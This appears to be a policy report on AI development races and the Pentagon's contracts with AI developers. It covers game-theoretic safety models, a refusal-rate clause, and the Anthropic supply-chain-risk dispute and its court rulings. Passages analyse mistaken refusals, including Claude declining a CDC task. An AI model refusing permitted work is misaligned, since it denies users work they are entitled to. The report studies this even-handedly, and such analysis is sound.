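|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.66 | 85% | 72% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 74% | 55% |

This illustrates only how safety scales, because it fixes the division of spending instead of finding the model's equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing its own spending. Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibria and found the same threshold. When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. They checked this and their other results at many parameter values but did not prove them.

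It is hard to say which side of the threshold AI is on. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they get bigger. This is mildly encouraging about offensive or harmful replies, but it is weak evidence about rare accidents, for which θ could be quite different.

### Subsidies for one developer

If d is above zero, a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap computing power on safety. A modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it intensifies competition without ending it.

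This result depends on developers competing for a fixed prize, with only relative performance deciding who wins. A developer that also wanted better AI for its own sake, or wanted it sooner, might keep racing after its rivals had fallen far behind. The model also does not allow firms to enter or leave the market. A government that followed the advice would depend on one supplier and so lose the main benefits of parallel awards.

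Jensen and colleagues also consider two developers of unequal ability, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same computing power. They compare halving the price of computing power for the stronger developer, the weaker one, both or neither. When safety and performance conflict very strongly, subsidising neither is safest. When the conflict is somewhat weaker, subsidising only the stronger one is safest. Helping the weaker developer catch up makes the contest closer, which gives both more to gain by cutting corners on safety. If safety and performance barely conflict, closing the gap does much less harm and can be the better policy.

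In the model, subsidising the more careful developer can backfire. Suppose one developer expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does. If the government subsidises this more careful developer, the rival has to cut corners to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to make up for the extra risk. If the government subsidises the less careful developer instead, that developer is under less pressure to cut corners, and its careful rival sacrifices less safety in response. For many parameter values, subsidising the less careful developer is safer.

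The answer also depends on how a "careful" developer is defined. Jensen and colleagues try another definition, in which the careful developer believes safety is harder to achieve than its rival does. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is safer when the two disagree enough, but often not when they disagree only a little. If every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful one may not be safer even when they disagree a lot.

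### What this implies for equal awards

Equal awards to several developers could have different effects in this model, depending on what the government pays for. A fixed sum would change nothing, because developers would receive it however they divided their spending, and the model already lets them buy as much computing power as they want. A developer short of cash, however, would probably spend the money, and the same sum adds proportionally more to a small developer's budget than to a large one's. Equal awards could then narrow the gap between developers, which is dangerous in the model when safety and performance conflict strongly. The Pentagon's awards are small compared with the developers' own spending, so any such effect is probably slight.

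A follow-on order for the winner is more worrying because it makes the prize bigger. Suppose the prize is worth $10 billion and a disaster would cost each developer $16 billion, or 1.6 times the prize. That is enough to deter the first move in the earlier example. If the government adds a $2 billion order for the winner, the ratio falls to 1.33 and cutting corners becomes profitable.

### Does another competitor make the race more dangerous?

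Economists disagree about this, and the disagreement comes down to how they add up the risk.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so the risk of disaster rises. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it once their number passes a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, according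 to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

A year earlier, one of the same economists reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In his model, the least restrained developer alone determines the risk, so a third developer that behaves like the first two adds no danger. A small gain in power is also less likely to change who wins when there are more rivals. His formula gives this result only if winning is worth less than avoiding a disaster; if winning is worth more, the pressure to be reckless is higher with three competitors than with two.

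Polborn's assumption suits a danger with one unknown threshold, such as the possibility, feared in 1942, that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. It is much less suitable for ordinary accidents with AI systems, because each developer's system can fail in its own way.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race. Each developer, or lab, chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated hazard of catastrophe by at least

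N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is now the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 8.25% a month. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of this, and another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Under a rule that bound all the labs and maximised their joint value, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify a month's delay.

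| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed, so the levels in this table are not forecasts. Comparing the rows is more informative, but this also depends on assumptions, especially that each new lab arrives with its own full supply of computing power.

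Paying several existing developers adds a competitor only if the money brings in a new developer or keeps one in the race that would otherwise have left. For the leading AI companies, the effect on the size of the prize therefore probably matters more than the effect on the number of rivals.

In Gan's model, each lab has a secure value that it keeps whoever wins, as long as there is no catastrophe. In the baseline, the prize is three times this value. Tripling the secure value lowers π to 0.25 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Tripling the prize instead raises π to 0.75 and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. A split award that guarantees every developer some future business resembles an increase in the secure value, while a winner-take-all order resembles an increase in the prize. The guarantee lowers the risk only if the developer would lose the business after a catastrophe,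 so money paid in advance does not have this effect.

A safety floor also helps in Gan's model, but less than it would if labs kept to the same speed. Raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The labs respond by raising the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from their customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety audits, will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

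A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

### When rivals hold back without an agreement

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other, which makes restraint easier. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

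Suppose racing at full speed raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. If the hazard is constant once AI is ahead of safety research, both firms earn more at the safe speed when the hazard is above 5% a year, but they may still end up racing. Racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, and restraint is the only stable outcome when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

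This is tacit coordination that improves safety, but a government that wanted faster delivery might see it as suppliers working against the buyer. Firms have more difficulty sustaining it when they can hide their most advanced systems, because a firm that stops coordinating can build a longer lead before its rival notices.

Firms may be too slow to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can deploy a system now or test it first and deploy later. Deploying early wins customers, but it also shows the rival whether the technology is safe. When testing reveals little, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk of deploying first.

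In Choi and colleagues' model, firms with similar technologies are more likely to release a system prematurely. Early release is most profitable when the rival's system is also safe, because the firm can then take customers from the rival, and similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm. This is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, but much less so for an accident that is already irreversible by the time anyone notices it.

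In the model, a single firm has the right incentives if the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, equals its customers' gains divided by its profit. A firm that pays $1 billion towards a $10 billion accident therefore has the right incentives only if its customers gain nine times its profit. Even then, competition can make firms deploy too early.

### Customers who pay for safety

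In all of these models, safety earns a developer nothing unless it prevents a disaster. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead starts from customers who lose money when an AI model misbehaves, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give travellers bad legal advice. The agencies pay more for a safer model, so its developer has a commercial reason to invest in safety.

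The supplier may still invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety training costs $6 million and saves ten customers $1 million each. A supplier that gets half of the savings would receive $5 million, so it would not do the training even though it would save $10 million in total.

In Tsoy's model, subsidising the supplier's safety work makes the final product safer only when the supplier already does so much that customers do no safety training of their own. Otherwise, customers do less as the supplier does more, and the final product is no safer. In that case, the government should subsidise the customers instead. Minimum safety standards and fines for accidents can also make models safer, but they reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the supplier out of the market.

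Tsoy's more hopeful conclusions depend on assumptions that the race models do not share. Tsoy's main model leaves out catastrophic risks and has only one supplier, so the competition is between that supplier's customers. These customers bear the accident costs and know how much safer an AI model becomes with more training. A government office is in a similar position when an unreliable AI model disrupts its own work, but it has much less reason to pay for protecting outsiders and usually can't measure the accident safety it would be paying for.

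Buyers could hire outside testers to measure safety, but the quality of the testing depends on how buyers pay for it. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that see how good their private regulator is before they decide how careful to be. Suppose good testing costs a regulator an extra 1, and the government pays the regulator 2 for each unsafe company it catches. Companies with a good regulator behave safely to avoid being caught, so the regulator earns no reward and loses the 1 it spent. Regulators therefore choose poor testing, which adds no cost.

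Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour. The good regulator then earns 2 − 1 = 1, while the poor one misses the behaviour and earns nothing. Such misses are hard to discover when accidents are rare.

### A laboratory test

Few researchers have tested these theories on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game in which each repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending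 after each one.

Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either, but their rival's behaviour did. In an analysis of 338 players, seeing the rival make an unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round.

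The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers had not planned either in advance. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas in most of the models a disaster hurts everyone. Each player had one rival and no subsidy, so the experiment did not test whether more rivals or government money would have changed their choices.

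*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players are language models, whose strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's.

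## What the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI developers pay for

The race models suggest that what AI developers hope to win from a government later influences them more than what it pays them now. The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI fit this pattern, since each can be worth up to $200 million but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to each at signing.

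### Four agreements on the same terms

OpenAI received its award in June 2025, and the other three developers received theirs in July. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) list all four awards as "fixed amount" other-transaction agreements for prototypes, so the Pentagon pays agreed sums and does not reimburse a developer's costs. xAI's award went to a company called AIQ Phase LLC.

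The four notices describe the work in almost the same words. Each developer will build prototypes with "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, for warfighting and administration. The Pentagon's AI office had earlier listed operational planning, intelligence, cyber operations, weapons development and autonomous systems among possible military uses, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects*. OpenAI's announcement emphasised uses further from combat, such as improving health care for service members' families.

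The notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years. OpenAI's agreement now lasts two years too. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of government contracts, shows that officials moved that agreement's end date from June 2026 to June 2027.

The $200 million is a maximum, which the Pentagon pays only if it takes up all its options for further work, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* explains. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* instead describes the deals as contracts under which officials place orders whenever a need arises. The official notices don't support that description, but the effect on a developer is similar, because it earns nothing beyond the first payment unless officials ask for more work.

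Each developer's contract has its own spending ceiling, so an order placed with one does not formally reduce what another can earn. The developers therefore compete much less than they would for a winner-take-all award. They still compete in practice, because an office that builds a planning tool on one company's model has less need of the others.

### Prototypes, briefings and risk forecasts

The public knew little else about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents. The Intercept got them by suing under freedom of information law, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government had heavily redacted many of the pages.

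The documents show that the Pentagon is buying advice as well as software. All four agreements set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the developers test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the developers brief officials on how well their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts also join officials in tabletop exercises, which are games that simulate real situations. Google agreed to run seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

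The developers must also provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers their next models might create. This is the clearest safety task among the terms The Intercept could read. It could be valuable, because developers learn about new capabilities months before anyone else and the Pentagon would otherwise have to find the dangers itself.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the companies are judging their own products. She told The Intercept that they have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have stressed risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. A developer has a reason to emphasize distant dangers, or ones its rivals handle badly, over faults in the system it is selling.

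Buying from four developers gives the Pentagon a partial remedy. If three forecasts mention a danger and the fourth leaves it out, officials can ask why. The comparison won't reveal a danger that all four developers have missed or would all prefer not to discuss, and officials need time to make it. The Intercept describes an exchange between each developer and the Pentagon, so a developer would not necessarily learn what its rivals had reported.

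Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement covers work on classified networks. It allows OpenAI to place its engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help staff install and use the system. Engineers working alongside a unit should notice failures sooner than a distant supplier would, but they also make the unit more dependent on OpenAI, which makes the company harder to replace.

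### Little sign of a safety test

None of the unredacted terms The Intercept describes makes payment depend on passing a safety test, but the redacted parts may contain such a condition. For example, the government blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

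The Pentagon also revealed very little about any testing done before the awards. In 2025 DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office how it had checked that the four models were safe enough for military use. An official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping, and declined to say more. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, thought the official should have promised to examine the companies' own tests.

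Testing during a prototype project is reasonable, because officials cannot test a military application before someone builds it. But as with any prototype agreement, this testing protects the Pentagon only if officials make safety a criterion for a successful prototype.

Officials may also lack the means to check. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had recently halved the size of its operational testing office, and that proper evaluation usually takes much longer than the department had allowed for these awards. She also pointed to an incident, at about the time of xAI's award, in which the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler after xAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions. The incident suggests that testing a model once is not enough, because a developer can change its behavior overnight without retraining it.

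The government tests new models before their release under separate voluntary agreements between the developers and the Commerce Department, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A developer could presumably drop out of that testing without breaching its Pentagon contract.

Access to the model and its data affects how much the Pentagon and the developers can learn about failures. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned in training. Without them, government testers can observe a model's answers but can't examine its workings or keep a fixed copy to test. Developers' use of data from military work is also restricted. OpenAI does not train its models on data from ChatGPT Mil, its version for the military's unclassified work, Fortune (2026) reported. That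 protects sensitive information, but OpenAI may not learn from mistakes unless users report them. Anthropic's agreement does provide for exchanging performance data and feedback from operations.

Government agencies can also fail to share what they learn from buying AI. GAO recommended that the Defense Department and three other agencies require officials to collect these lessons so that other agencies can use them, and all four agreed.

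### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that, according to a term in one of the released documents, the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would turn down military requests as rarely as possible.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that they agreed to this. OpenAI says the document is an early draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon removed it from the final agreement. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there had been a mix-up between the released files and the executed contract.

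Some evidence goes against them. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the files it received is labeled a draft. The clause appears in version P00003 of the contract, and a separate document signed by both sides on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

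None of this settles the matter, because a draft and the final text could easily have had the same number. The Intercept published the documents, but it is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a disinterested party. In its denial, OpenAI concedes that the Pentagon asked for the clause. If OpenAI's account is right, a developer with several rivals refused a term and kept the contract.

Paying for fewer refusals would most directly affect limits on use, because refusals are one way developers enforce those limits. It could either improve or worsen accident safety. Many refusals are mistakes, such as when a model refuses to summarise a report because it describes a bombing. Removing these makes the model more useful without making an accident more likely, and it could prevent harm when, for example, a cyber-defence team urgently needs to understand malicious code.

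Other refusals prevent accidents. An AI agent might decline to delete records that it can't restore, or to estimate a target's location from data that are too poor. A single refusal rate mixes both kinds together. Suppose an office makes 10,000 requests, of which the model ought to decline 100:

| Version of the model | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals | Refusal rate | Dangerous requests carried out |
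|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 320 | 4% | 20 |
| Better judgement | 80 | 20 | 1% | 20 |
| Fewer refusals of every kind | 20 | 80 | 1% | 80 |

Both new versions have cut the refusal rate to 1%, so a buyer who measures only that rate would pay the same for either. The last version carries out four times as many dangerous requests, and it is probably easier to build, because teaching a model to judge requests better takes more work than teaching it to comply. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem arises again here because refusals are easy to count, while deciding which were correct takes skilled people and time.

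A system's refusal rate would not by itself determine whether it is safe. Many failures involve no refusal, as when a model invents a fact and an analyst puts it into a report. Human approval of important actions could also catch some of the requests that a more compliant model lets through. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in February 2026 that the government would let the company build its own "safety stack" (Fortune, 2026), which would let it keep some control of its safeguards.

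### Small sums for the developers

The payments are tiny for companies of this size. Fortune reported in November 2026, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. Spread over two years, the full $200 million would come to $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. The Pentagon committed $2 million at signing, which Anthropic takes in about every 16 minutes.

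The contract was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when it signed. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and at that rate $100 million a year would have been about 1.8% of its annual revenue. According to Breaking Defense, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, so the same sum would have been 1% of its revenue.

The Pentagon may never spend anything close to the ceiling. By the end of March 2026, its commitments to OpenAI under the agreement had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov. Public records may leave out money for classified work, and the Pentagon can pay for AI through other agreements. For instance, HigherGov lists a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI, to which US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million in October 2025. Even so, headlines about $200 million awards greatly overstate what the developers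 could count on.

Sums this small are unlikely to change how a company trains its main models, which it sells mostly to other customers. They could affect the versions it adapts for the military, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov or the custom ChatGPT that OpenAI built for unclassified work. The Pentagon can therefore influence the safeguards in those versions more easily than those in the products everyone else uses.

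The developers' pricing also suggests that they want something other than immediate revenue. A month after its Pentagon award, Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, according to the government's central purchasing agency (GSA, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its licence fee for governments, normally $15 a month per user, and halved its usage charges (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). Companies often start with low prices to win customers who will pay more later, so these offers are also an attempt to secure future sales.

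### What else developers stand to gain or lose

Future orders are the most obvious attraction. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project "is structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". Such follow-on work can be valuable. The Pentagon's notice of OpenAI's award also lists a contract worth up to $96 million, won the same day by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, to install wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners. Booz Allen faced no competitors because the order followed a prototype project.

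The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that the Pentagon followed these contracts in 2026 by signing agreements with eight companies to use AI on classified networks. With so many suppliers, a developer gains less by beating any one rival, which in the race models reduces the pressure to cut corners. But being left out altogether hurts a developer more if all its main rivals are included.

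Access to military work is also valuable because a developer that has seen the Pentagon's test datasets and plans can build a better product for the Pentagon's next order. Outsiders can't easily buy that knowledge. Working with the Pentagon also lets a developer advise it on what to buy. A developer that is good at safety testing could argue for strict tests that its rivals would struggle to pass, while one that is behind could argue that such tests are premature.

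The contracts also help the developers' reputations. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said the $200 million ceiling "reflects the Department's trust in OpenAI", a useful endorsement when selling to banks or hospitals. OpenAI and xAI both launched government divisions alongside their awards. The Pentagon's endorsement could reward safety if customers believed that the department had examined the models closely, but it has given them little evidence that it did.

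The government's goodwill may be worth more than all of these, because the government can hurt a company's business well beyond the contract itself. After Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Every defence contractor then had to certify that it did not use Anthropic's models in its work for the Pentagon, according to Space War. A threat that large could push a developer to take much more care to prevent accidents, but the Pentagon used it in a dispute over limits on how the models could be used.

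## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Judge Rita Lin relied mainly on undisputed facts in the order.

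Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a usage policy that came to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy for military use had always contained the two bans, but the Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and signed the $200 million agreement of July 2025.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the bans, because it could not see how the military used Claude Gov and could not change the model or switch it off once the military had installed it.

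### The January memo

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave officials 180 days to make "any lawful use" a standard term in every contract for AI services (Tillipman, 2026). Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement scholar Tillipman reads this as covering a model's built-in refusals as well as its contract wording.

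Hegseth's rule let suppliers forbid only uses that were already illegal. It therefore set a maximum on their restrictions, whereas a safety floor would set a minimum.

By then, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was negotiating by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another vendor if it preferred one.

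Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports that identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January and the contractor as the software company Palantir. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

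### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for foreign adversaries that might sabotage its systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Treating Claude as essential enough to require the second measure conflicted with treating it as too dangerous to use.

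Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the military switched away from its technology.

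Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. They had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's Sam Altman later admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". After a public backlash, he announced amendments on 2 March, including a statement that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

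OpenAI has described these terms as protecting much the same things that Anthropic wanted to protect. The main differences, in Tillipman's analysis and the court record, are in who decides what the limits mean and who can enforce them:

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI says it has |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | A ban on mass domestic surveillance | A ban on intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
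| Autonomous weapons | A ban on fully autonomous weapons | References to existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic | The government |
| How the developer enforces them | Through the contract, with no view of how the military uses the model | Through cloud-only access, its own safeguards and security-cleared staff |

The word "intentionally" could leave a large gap in the ban. Suppose an analyst asks a model to trace a foreign suspect's contacts, and the model also produces detailed profiles of several Americans. The analyst did not set out to watch them, so the Pentagon could argue that the ban does not apply. Amodei had warned officials that Claude could collect more information about Americans than the user intended in cases like this.

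OpenAI also says that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later policy changes would not loosen the limits. That would be a useful protection, but officials would still interpret those laws first, and often nobody else would do so before the system is in use. If OpenAI disagreed with their interpretation, its options would depend on the type of contract, which it has not disclosed. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards, while under an other transaction agreement it has only the remedies it negotiated.

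OpenAI appears better able to enforce its limits than Anthropic was. It says it runs the models in the cloud, controls access to them and can update the filters that check for forbidden uses. If so, it could block a forbidden request immediately, while Anthropic could only object if it happened to find out about one. Outsiders can't check this, because the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment.

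These safeguards are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Officials said they feared that a vendor might disable its model during an operation. Anthropic had no technical means of doing this, whereas OpenAI, by its own account, may be able to block individual uses. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they left officials to interpret the law and so appeared to remove the risk of a vendor interrupting an operation. She also points out that nobody has explained whether OpenAI's safeguards or a lawful government request would prevail if the two conflicted.

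### Replacing Claude on classified networks

The Pentagon had contracts with four developers in 2025, but Claude was the only one of their models in use on its classified networks, so the Pentagon effectively had a single supplier for classified work.

The Pentagon set out to change that in May 2026, when it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Some of the eight mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so they are not all interchangeable. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* notes that it was unclear how many of them already had permission to operate on those networks.

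Michael said that by 10 September the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and expected to finish by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the military switched Maven, the Palantir system that helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets, "months ago".

The Pentagon needed a little over six months to mostly replace a model it had built into its planning and targeting. NASA has waited since 2014 for a second working crew capsule. A government can drop an AI developer much more easily than a spacecraft maker if rivals have comparable models and the developer keeps working during the changeover.

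The quality of the replacements is less clear. Michael said that users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he had a strong incentive to present the change as a success. Another US official told Vincent that people could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. That official mainly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, such as its inability to build agents or read email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

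### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The broader sanctions were in force only briefly. On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on business with contractors and the designation under the older law. In April the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict in order to spare one company financial harm.

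Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. The government's whole written case was a four-page memo that Michael produced on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. During the lawsuit, the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

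Officials had also behaved as though they did not fear sabotage. Michael was still trying to reach a deal after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and by April other parts of the government were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but it could not impose penalties on this scale on a company for criticising it.

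On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law with a wider definition, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. The majority held that this definition requires no bad motive, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court.

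Anthropic's lack of a remote off-switch did not persuade the majority, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that Claude had more than once declined tasks from government users. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic promptly fixed the problem.

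In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law was aimed at deliberate subversion and did not cover a company that openly enforces its contract. Bot Mutiny reports that she warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

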